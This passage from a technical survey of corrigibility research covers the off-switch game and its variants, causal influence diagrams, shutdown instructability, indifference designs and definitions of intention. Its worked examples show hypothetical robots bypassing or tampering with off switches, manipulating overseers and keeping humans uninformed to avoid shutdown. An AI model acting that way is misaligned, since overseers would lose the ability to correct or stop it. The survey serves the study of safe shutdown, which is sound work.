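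Harris and Suo started every experiment they reported with an A that moved randomly. They mention that early tests with other starting policies gave quite different results, and that predictable policies mostly made H easier for A to exploit. In the game of Chicken, the effect can go the other way. They regard their setup as a model of the extreme case in which AI learns far faster than people, and they describe their results as examples, not a systematic study. The setup can't represent a human who notices what the AI is doing and responds, and it can't be used to test whether two agents with the same goal would come into conflict because neither could be sure of the other.

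### Is power rivalrous?

Tarsney gives an example in which deferential friends all have absolute power over the same pizza, but leaves open exactly when one agent's power comes at another's expense. This is easy to work out for games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, c. A player's power can be measured as the best payoff that player could get if everyone else kept their current strategy. This is at least as much as the player is getting now, so the players' powers add up to at least c. They add up to c exactly when nobody can do better by changing strategy, which is the definition of an equilibrium. So in equilibrium, one player can have more power only if others have less.

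This does not necessarily hold away from equilibrium. If two people playing rock-paper-scissors both always choose rock, each could win every round by switching to paper. Until one of them switches, both have as much power as the game allows.

In most situations involving people and AI, the total payoff isn't fixed. Two drivers in a game of Chicken can lose 20 points between them or none, and agents with identical rewards benefit from each other's freedom. Whether a robot's power comes at a human's expense therefore depends on how much their goals overlap and whether the human can respond to what the robot does.

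## The off-switch game and what its result depends on

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that a robot can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. Soares and colleagues had expected such uncertainty to give an agent no reason to let anyone stop it. The proof depends on assumptions about what the human knows, what the robot is trying to achieve and how much is lost by asking, and other researchers have since dropped most of them.

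### Why the robot waits

The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, propose an action and wait, or take the action without asking, which includes disabling the switch. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the human's utility.

In the running example, the human chooses rationally and knows whether the action is worth +10 or −10, but the robot knows only that +10 has probability 0.6 and −10 has probability 0.4.

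| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot therefore waits. More generally, let U be the worth of the action. Waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains 0.1 by waiting.

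### The human as a chance event

If the human is replaced by a chance event that permits the action half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Acting is worth 2, so the robot bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this comparison. More generally, if chance permits the action with probability p, waiting is worth p·E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

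The robot has the same goal and beliefs in both versions, but a press no longer gives any information about the action. The human presses only when the action is bad, so her press prevents a loss of 10, whereas the chance event stops good actions as often as bad ones. Since the robot can't learn anything before the action happens, it may as well treat the action's value as the average, 2.

The reversal comes from assuming that the press is independent of the action's worth. Decision theory allows this assumption but doesn't require it, so the reversal isn't quite a difference between decision theory and game theory. A decision theorist could instead model a chance event that permits the action only when it is good, and waiting would again be worth 6. The game rules out the assumption by giving the human knowledge and a payoff of her own. The informal story gives no reason to think that people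 press off switches at random, so a robot that resists only because of this assumption is an artifact of the formalism.

However, the off-switch game also adds the premise that the robot's payoff is the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be, which is why the robot defers. In Omohundro's example, the robot wants to play chess. It learns from a press of the off switch that somebody wants it off, not that chess is worth less than it thought. The single-agent shutdown theorems don't assume that the agent's payoff is the human's utility, so they don't conflict with the off-switch result.

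Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation: the robot has no other way to learn what the action is worth. If it did, it might disable the switch, learn the action's value, and then decide whether to take it. In the example, a free and perfect test would also be worth 6, so the robot would be indifferent between running the test and deferring to the human. If the human sometimes made mistakes, the robot would prefer the test. Soares and colleagues raise a similar worry about an agent that studies what satisfies people but doesn't let them interfere.

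### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deference requires a human who chooses reasonably well. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a simple way to calculate how well. Game theory assumes rational players, so they represent a fallible human as a rational player whose utility function is drawn at random. With probability p she has her real utility function, and otherwise she has its exact opposite and makes the wrong choice. In the running example, waiting is then worth

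0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 4.

Waiting for a human who is always right has an expected payoff of 6. If the human is right only half the time, the expected payoff is 1, the same as with the chance event. The robot prefers waiting to acting only if p, the probability that the human is right, is above 0.6.

That threshold equals the robot's own probability that the action is good. To see why, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, with q at least one half, and the human is right with probability p. Acting is worth 10(2q − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1), so waiting is better exactly when p is greater than q. The robot therefore waits only if the human is right more often than the robot would be if it went ahead. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will bypass a human who is right 90% of the time.

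Whether the robot defers also depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. If she always stops bad actions, the robot in the original example defers to her until she also stops almost two thirds of the good ones. If she never stops a good action, she only has to stop an occasional bad one for the robot to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Their human allows an action worth U with probability

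π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, she is right about 73% of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only about 52% of the time when 1 point is. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction).

A correction means the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because she is more likely to allow better actions, which is why it contains the slope π′. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. For the chance event the slope is zero, leaving only a loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

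Making the robot more uncertain, as the formula suggests, leads to worse choices if the robot becomes less sure than its evidence warrants. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as it should have been given the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

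### Mistakes in the goal and the cost of asking

The off-switch game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot maximises a reward function that only the human knows. The programmers still have to write down which reward functions are possible and how likely each one is. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which a mistake in either removes the robot's incentive to obey.

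Two small changes to the running example show how this can happen. Suppose the programmers leave out the possibility that the action is bad. The robot then expects 10 from acting and at most 10 from waiting, so if it thinks the human might press by mistake, it acts. Suppose instead that they include the bad case but score it as +1 rather than −10. The robot is still uncertain and the human never makes mistakes, but acting now appears to be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, while waiting is worth 6 because the human will stop the bad action. The robot acts, although acting is still worth only 2 to the human.

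People need an off switch most when the programmers have made this kind of mistake. Carey therefore argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions. For example, a system might need only one small, verified module to work correctly, rather than the whole prior or reward function to be right. The simple ways of building such a guarantee into a robot that learns human values also have problems.

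The result also assumes that asking doesn't lower the payoff. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results fail without this assumption, according to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). If asking lowers the payoff by c, waiting is worth 6 − c in the running example, and the robot asks only if c is below 4. A robot that is 95% sure of a good action gains 0.5 by waiting for a perfect human, so it will go ahead without asking if the interruption lowers the payoff by 0.6. If asking always lowers the payoff by the same amount, the robot will ask less as it learns more about what people want.

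### Does the robot want to know?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that a lone agent can't expect to lose from free information. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that AI systems may not meet the theorem's conditions.

Good's agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. An agent that uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one may also turn down free information. Designers could have good reasons to build such agents, since many people dislike risk and often lack the evidence for a precise probability.

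Even an agent that maximises expected utility may fail to conditionalize. Exact updating is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a fast method that works in every case. A sophisticated agent would also know that its updating mechanism could fail. Neth argues that if an agent thinks there is any chance it will update wrongly, it should refuse free information in at least one situation.

These doubts don't affect the simplest version of the game. Waiting gives 10 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, which is at least as much as either alternative in each case. A robot that avoids dominated strategies will therefore wait, whatever its attitude to risk. It doesn't have to update its beliefs, because the human makes the final decision. Neth's objection applies when the human's answer can mislead, or when the robot has to interpret the answer and decide for itself.

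A robot can also refuse information without resisting shutdown. If the human makes the wrong choice in 5% of cases, waiting carries a 2% chance of losing 10. A robot that judges each option by its worst possible outcome will then switch itself off, because switching off can't lose anything. Such a robot would be more dangerous if stopping were the worst outcome, as it might be for a car on a motorway.

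The standard argument for deference thus relies on the kind of agent that coherence arguments are supposed to predict. Thornley's remedy for the shutdown problem instead requires a robot with incomplete preferences. A designer who wants to use both would have to show that such a robot still values what it can learn from people.

Neth also argues that even a robot that values learning may receive the wrong message. In his example, a robot, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for a human, Alice. Rob thinks its worth to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, because there is a 60% chance that the hotel has positive worth to Alice, and its average worth in that case is 30. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but he gains only 0.5 by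 doing so.

Suppose the line is noisy and flips Alice's answer 2% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5, or about 39.7, so Rob books the hotel without asking. In the first version of the example, Rob would still ask if the line flipped 30% of Alice's answers.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and let each player observe only part of the situation. They still assume that the players have the same payoff, feedback is free and the human is rational.

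In their main example, a human wants an AI system to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has some code that works only on the older version or only on the newer one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
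| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it has an average payoff of −1 for version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 for version 2.0, so she agrees. Their average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the result is

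(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

This is the only optimal pair of policies. Asking the human carries no penalty and she never errs given what she knows, but the AI still bypasses her in half of all cases. If the AI asked about every piece of code, she couldn't tell whether it was the kind that might crash her computer. Because the AI asks only about modern code, she can infer from the request that the code is modern. If they could tell each other everything, they would run the code only when it was compatible and get 2.

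Garber and colleagues also prove a result for cases where one player's observations are redundant, meaning they reveal nothing about the situation beyond what the other player's observations reveal. If the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits. If the human's are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits. Neither player has to know the whole situation. The first case includes the original off-switch game, because only the human has private information there.

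It would be natural to expect the cases in between to vary smoothly, so that informing the human or restricting the AI's information would lead to more deference. Neither is true in general. In another version of the example, the human's system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two types:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
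| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version, the players do best when the AI always waits and she agrees only on version 2.0. This gives them (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI does best to run type A without asking and to wait only with type B. She then refuses on 1.0 and agrees on the other two, which gives them (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

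Her extra knowledge lets them avoid the one disastrous combination and go ahead in every other case, but only if she can infer from being asked that the code is type B. So the AI defers less because she knows more. Garber and colleagues prove that making the AI less informed can also make it defer less. Better information never lowers the payoff the two can achieve together, but it can change which of them makes the decision.

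Letting the AI talk to the human first only partly solves the problem. If the AI can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always waits. But if it can choose from only a limited set of messages, adding one message to the set can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These results assume that the human draws inferences from the fact that the AI asked her. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who doesn't, and both surprising effects on deference remain. Giving such a human better information can also lower the payoff, which could give an AI a reason to keep her uninformed.

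Garber and colleagues argue that a human may have reason to object even to a policy that maximises her own payoff, because a payoff function may not express everything she cares about. Abel and colleagues showed this problem for Markov rewards. The human may also be unable to tell whether an AI is bypassing her because it knows the code is legacy code or because of a mistake in its goal. It is an open question whether examples like these are common in practice.

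### Learning from the human's choices

The original game takes the robot's beliefs about the human's utility as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model how the robot forms them. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message, and another player responds to it. Here the message is a record of the human's choices between pairs of options. The robot uses it to estimate her utility, then carries out a new option, keeps the existing one or lets her decide.

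Benavoli and colleagues criticise the earlier model by Wängberg and colleagues because a human who errs by minimising her own utility is unrealistic. Their human is boundedly rational, meaning that her abilities are limited. She adds random noise to her estimate of each option, so she is more likely to choose wrongly when two options are close. Waiting then compares with the alternatives as follows:

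| | Robot is certain of her utility | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Never worse | Always best |
| Human makes mistakes | Never best | Depends on the amounts |

So if people make mistakes, a robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom made 30 noisy choices. A robot that learned a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, even when they updated their beliefs approximately. This partly answers Neth's point about computation, because although approximate updating may break the guarantee, it didn't remove deference in these simulations.

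If the human's only limitation is that she can't tell close options apart, she has no reason to lie about her preferences, since the robot is trying to satisfy them. But in a single round, if random noise will make her choose the worse option, her best move can be to send the robot a misleading message about which option is better for her. Benavoli and colleagues say this would not be the best strategy over repeated rounds, but leave the proof to later work.

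If sending messages is costly, a robot that is certain of her utility always goes ahead without her, even if she is perfectly rational.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that these models need two more features. One is a way for the human to say that she can't compare two options. Suppose she cares about both speed and safety, and one design scores 3 on speed and 1 on safety, while another scores 1 and 3. If she has to choose, she may weight speed slightly more one day and safety slightly more the next. The robot sees her contradict herself and concludes that she makes mistakes. By the table above, a robot that is certain of her utility will then never defer to her. Companies create the same problem when they train chatbots on people's choices between two answers and don't allow "neither".

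If the human can report that the options are incomparable, each payoff becomes a pair of numbers, one for speed and one for safety. Waiting for a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is clearly better. This restores only part of the original result, because the robot may be unable to compare waiting with acting, and so waiting may not be best. The argument also doesn't show that incomplete preferences are always necessary, since an uncertain robot might still defer to a human who seemed inconsistent, depending on the amounts at stake. The incomplete preferences here are the human's, whereas Thornley wants the robot's preferences to be incomplete.

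The other feature is meant to make the robot obey an explicit command to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues first give the robot a bonus for following the human's instruction to shut down or stay on. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, because a robot with a fixed preference for either state would disobey when told to choose the other. The bonus must also be larger than anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If disobeying can gain at most 10 points on a task, a bonus of 11 is enough. But if disobeying lets the robot finish three such tasks, it could gain up to 30 points, and the bonus is too small.

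An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but it would also give every obedient plan infinite value, so the robot couldn't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexicographic utilities, with which the robot compares plans by obedience first and by task performance only if they tie. These are the non-Archimedean utilities of their paper's title, and they violate continuity.

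Giving obedience strict priority is necessary only if there is no limit to what the robot could gain by disobeying. If there is a known limit, a large finite bonus for obedience is enough, as in Nayebi's weighted sum. Strict priority also causes trouble when obedience is uncertain. A plan that makes the robot a billionth more likely to comply than any other plan would be chosen, however much worse it is at the task. Benavoli and colleagues see a similar problem with a top-priority rule against killing, which could forbid a robot to drive at all. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle, because its meaning is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

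In their model, the human gives the instruction before the robot does anything, so the robot can't influence what the human says. If the robot could act earlier, the problem Soares and colleagues found would return, because the robot is fully rewarded for obeying either instruction but can do more work if the human tells it to stay on.

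## Causal diagrams: incentives, control and shutdown

In the off-switch game, whether the robot waits depends on probabilities and payoffs. A causal influence diagram omits both and shows only which variables influence which, so whatever follows from the diagram holds for all probabilities and payoffs consistent with its arrows. The results are therefore very general, but they also mean something different from results in the off-switch game.

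### When a path makes an incentive possible

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, formalised the idea of influencing something as a means to an end. Take an agent with a single decision D and a utility U, and let X be some other variable. Write X_d for the value X would have had if the agent had decided d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

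E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U].

The agent makes its best decision, but X alone responds as if the agent had chosen d. If this changes the expected utility, the agent's influence over X matters to its goal.

The earlier robot gets 10 for staying on and can cut the chance of a press from 40% to 10% by tampering with the switch. Its expected value is 9 if it tampers and 6 if it leaves the switch alone. If it tampered but the switch behaved as if it hadn't, its expected value would fall from 9 to 6. The robot therefore has an incentive to control whether it stays on.

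Everitt and colleagues proved that we can check for possible incentives without any numbers. A diagram "admits" an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path

D → … → X → … → U.

If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d makes no difference. When there is one, we can always find numbers for which the replacement changes the utility.

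The main example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the user's later opinions, and with it the possible incentive to change them.

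An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to that variable. Designers of a robot with an off switch want the robot to have a response incentive on the human's shutdown request but no incentive to control that request. Omohundro's chess-playing robot has no reason to respond to the request, but it has a reason to control whether it stays on.

### From "some model" to "most goals"

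Bostrom claims that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals, but the path test establishes only that an incentive exists in at least one model with the given arrows. If being on is worth 20 or 0, depending on a coin toss, and being off is worth 10, then being on still influences the robot's utility, but the robot has no incentive to control whether it is on.

An instrumental control incentive also doesn't show whether the robot favors being on or off. If the robot gets 10 for being off and 0 for staying on, it still has an instrumental control incentive on the same variable, but it does better if someone presses the switch. If we draw the values of "on" and "off" independently from the same continuous distribution, the robot almost certainly has an incentive to control the switch, and half the time that incentive is to be off.

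The earlier figures of 75% and 25% depended on how many "on" and "off" states the modeller counted. The diagram is the same in both cases, because arrows don't show how many values a variable can take. The path test therefore doesn't depend on the count, but it also can't establish the claim about most goals. To establish that claim, we would need to add a distribution over utilities, which would bring back the problem of how to count states.

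Even a real incentive may not affect behaviour because, as Thorstad points out, what helps with one goal may conflict with another. If the robot also dislikes tampering by 4 points, it expects only 5 from tampering and 6 from leaving the switch alone, so it doesn't tamper. If it could have the 10% chance of a press without tampering, it would expect 9. By the definition, then, it has an incentive to control whether it stays on, even though its best policy is not to interfere.

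The path test is therefore better at ruling incentives out than at showing that an agent will act on them. If the diagram has no path, the incentive can't arise, whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of incentives and that the modeller has to know the causal relationships. The method also assumes a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

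### Three conditions for safe shutdown

Carey and Everitt place the human's utility at the end of their shutdown diagram, D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. They treat shutting the robot down as successful if the human's expected utility is at least 0, the level they count as neutral. A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

1. Obedience: if we set the request to "shut down", the robot and any agents it has built shut down with certainty. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
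2. Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the robot continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
3. Caution: shutting the robot down would have a non-negative expected utility for the human.

The proof that these conditions are enough is short. Consider any situation the human might find herself in. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, she asks the robot to shut down and it does. If continuing would be at least as good, she loses nothing by letting it go on. In every situation she therefore does at least as well as she would with shutdown, so

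E[U] ≥ E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution. In the running example, a human who can judge the action gets 6, and one who knows nothing beyond the odds lets the robot act and gets 2. One who always asks for shutdown gets 0, which also satisfies the theorem.

Without the caution condition, a robot could first make itself essential to the water supply, so that switching it off is worth −20. A vigilant human would then let it go ahead with an action worth −10. The definition of obedience uses an intervention to cover requests that the human would never actually make. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version that covers only requests that do occur, but a robot that meets only this version might ignore the first unexpected request.

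*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) sets an even lower standard. It defines an agent as not resisting shutdown if the agent eventually enters a shutdown state, even if it first stalls or influences the decision to shut it down.

### What happens to manipulation

Shutdown instructability covers most of the four informal criteria for corrigibility from Soares and colleagues. The robot has to shut down on request, the request has to reach the mechanism that stops it, and any agents it builds have to stop too. Shutdown instructability only partly covers the criterion against manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that a robot could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the combination is good for the human, she has no reason to request shutdown. The robot could even manipulate her into being vigilant.

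They argue that a cautious robot that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by deceiving the human or withholding information. I think this is too strong. Suppose the robot can either show the human whether its action is good or hide this from her. If it hides it, her expected utility from letting it act is +2, so she counts as vigilant even if she doesn't request shutdown. The robot meets all three conditions, but it has avoided shutdown in the 40% of cases where she would have stopped it had she known, and her expected utility has fallen from 6 to 2. The conditions prevent this only when the action is bad on average, because a vigilant human who is uninformed will then always request shutdown.

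The original criterion also concerned what the agent attempts. Carey and Everitt deliberately define their property by the robot's behaviour and its consequences, which are easier to test than its intentions. The property depends on both the robot and the human, so the same robot can have it with an attentive overseer but not with a distracted one. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can have negative expected utility for the human, and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. For example, if an action is worth −2 on average and the human never objects, an obedient robot will do harm.

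A robot might also know when to shut down without being told. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if it shuts the robot down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, regardless of her instructions. Combined with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees a non-negative expected utility. But a shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate a user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite, which is what the user really wanted. If the user's values changed so that being obeyed was all that mattered, this policy would give the user a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

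Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction. A non-obstructive robot leaves the human at least as well off as shutdown would, even if her values and requests change, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant. This is a reason to want obedience even from a robot that already understands what people want.

### Three designs compared

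Utility indifference compensates the robot for shutdown, which makes it plan as if it had observed that nobody pressed the button. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the observation with interventions. The robot maximises

E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)],

where U_N rewards ordinary work and U_S rewards shutting down. It prepares for both cases but gains nothing by making either more likely, because the interventions cut the arrow from D₁ to H.

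This repairs both of the counterexamples from Soares and colleagues. The robot no longer has a reason to build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, and it scores the software for heavy machinery differently:

| Software | Work if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the machinery | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
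| Doesn't halt it | 10.01 | −1,000 | 10.01 | −989.99 |

Only the robot with causal indifference keeps the feature that halts the machinery. In Carey and Everitt's framework, utility indifference works only if the robot will still be able to obey no matter what it did earlier. Causal indifference needs only some obedient policy to exist, because the robot then has a reason to choose one.

Causal indifference still doesn't make an AI system keep the human well informed. In an example by Carey and Everitt, the human is equally likely to want the system on or off, and the system can manipulate her so that she sometimes fails to request a shutdown she wants. If manipulation brings it any extra reward, the system manipulates her and then obeys her instructions. Her expected utility is −1/4, so she would do better to switch it off. Carey and Everitt's positive result for causal indifference depends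 mostly on the assumption that the best policy under it ensures vigilance.

The third design is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot maximises the human's utility, as in the off-switch game. This gives the robot a reason to keep her reports informative, but not necessarily to follow her instructions. In Carey and Everitt's example, she prefers one of three actions, numbered 0 to 2, and the robot can manipulate her for a small gain. It believes that manipulation will make her report the next number up, so it manipulates her and subtracts one from her report. Her expected utility is slightly above 2/3 if the robot is right, but −2/3 if manipulation doesn't change her report. If the robot left her alone and followed her instruction, her expected utility would be 2/3 in either case.

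Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that always produces a shutdown instructable policy if one exists. The robot can maximise any reward, subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could write that down could have the robot maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this problem, and suggest approximating vigilance by having AI systems debate a plan in front of the human, and caution by penalising large or irreversible effects. Nayebi makes the same objection to their framework, but Nayebi's own guarantee that the human benefits uses their theorem, so it also assumes a vigilant human.

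### Defining an attempt

Excluding attempts to manipulate requires a definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good as the one it took, had the alternative also guaranteed that outcome. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. He wouldn't have lit the fire if he was going to get the money anyway, but he would still have lit it if the car was going to be destroyed anyway.

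Suppose the robot discovers 10 facts if it stays on, or 9 if it stays on after spending time tampering. With the earlier chances of a press, tampering is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If leaving the switch alone were guaranteed to keep the robot on as often as tampering does, it would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot would then have no reason to tamper, so its intention in tampering is to stay on. Under the full definition, whether the robot intentionally caused an outcome also depends on the individual case. If nobody was going to press the switch, the robot didn't intentionally cause itself to stay on, because it would have stayed on anyway.

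Ward and colleagues prove that intentions have the same graphical test as instrumental control incentives. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome's variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility, and for any such path, the agent intends the outcome in at least one model. Within a given model, though, an agent can have the incentive without the intention. The robot whose utility function subtracted 4 points for tampering had an incentive to control whether it stayed on, but it left the switch alone and so did not intend to stay on.

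Adding a condition about intention to shutdown instructability would exclude the robot that cures cancer while deliberately manipulating people for computing power. But a ban on intentionally influencing shutdown requests would not replace the vigilance condition. The causally indifferent system manipulates the human for some other reward, and her failure to request shutdown is an unintended side effect, like the damage to Alice's car, so the ban would not cover it.

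The definition depends on what the agent believes, which is hard to inspect in a real system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. This test gives the same results as the original definition if the agent adapts optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then placed the coin directly in front of the agent. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin.

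Ward and colleagues ran similar tests on the language model GPT-4. When told to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple". Another test was less clear. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that mentioning C-4 may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. The added statement both guaranteed that the user knew how to make C-4 and named the explosive. A prompt that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it would help separate the two effects.

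Later work has not settled on one definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes a formal definition as an open problem and proposes a measure for agents in Markov decision processes based on the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a goal. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions are rewarded without modelling the world. A legal definition of intent requires that someone wants an outcome, believes an action might bring it about and acts on that belief, but it does not mention planning. A model-free agent could plausibly want what it gets rewarded for, but it is less clear that it has beliefs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of a system, where the question is whether a particular outcome is the reason for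 its architecture.

### How much depends on the drawing

All these results take the diagram as given. A missing arrow is a strong claim, because it means one variable has no direct influence on another in any model. If a designer forgets that the robot can talk to its overseer and leaves out the arrow from D₁ to H, the path test will show no possible incentive to influence the request. Drawing every arrow that might exist is safer, but then nearly every variable may lie on a path to the utility, in which case the test rules out almost nothing.

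*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that even an agreed diagram can be read in two ways. Its example is again the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. If the designers trained the predictive model on past users, the data already include the effects of posts on people's opinions. A change in how people react to posts would then change the predictions, and so the recommender's policy. On this reading, the system does influence users in a goal-directed way, although the diagram has no path through their later opinions. Everitt and colleagues probably meant a different kind of model, but the diagram doesn't distinguish between the two.

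The result also depends on the diagram's level of detail. Some learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. If we draw only the critic as an agent, its goal is accurate prediction, and the path test detects no incentive to influence the world or the reward. If we draw the whole system as one agent, the test detects incentives to influence both.

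The path test also assumes that the agent treats its decision as an intervention. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that earlier incentive analysis used causal decision theory and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives. The robot that built the arm, for example, acted as if it could influence the coin, even though no arrow leads from the arm to the coin.

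### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues try to replace some of the modeller's judgement with experiments. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their method gives each variable a second node for the rule that determines its value. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse knows, the mouse changes direction, so the diagram has an arrow from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. The mouse also responds to changes in how slippery the ice is. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops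 responding to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.

The same experiment could distinguish a robot that guards its switch only so it can do its task from one that values staying on for its own sake. The experimenter changes how the switch works, lets the robot learn about the change, and sees whether it behaves differently. The experimenter then makes staying on irrelevant to the task and repeats the test. The first kind of robot should stop adapting, while the second should continue.

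Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the method recovers the right arrows and correctly labels the decisions and utilities. The experimenter must be able to change the rule for every variable in any way, and the agents must learn about each change and respond optimally. For software systems, where experiments are easy to run, the method leaves researchers much less freedom to draw a convenient diagram.

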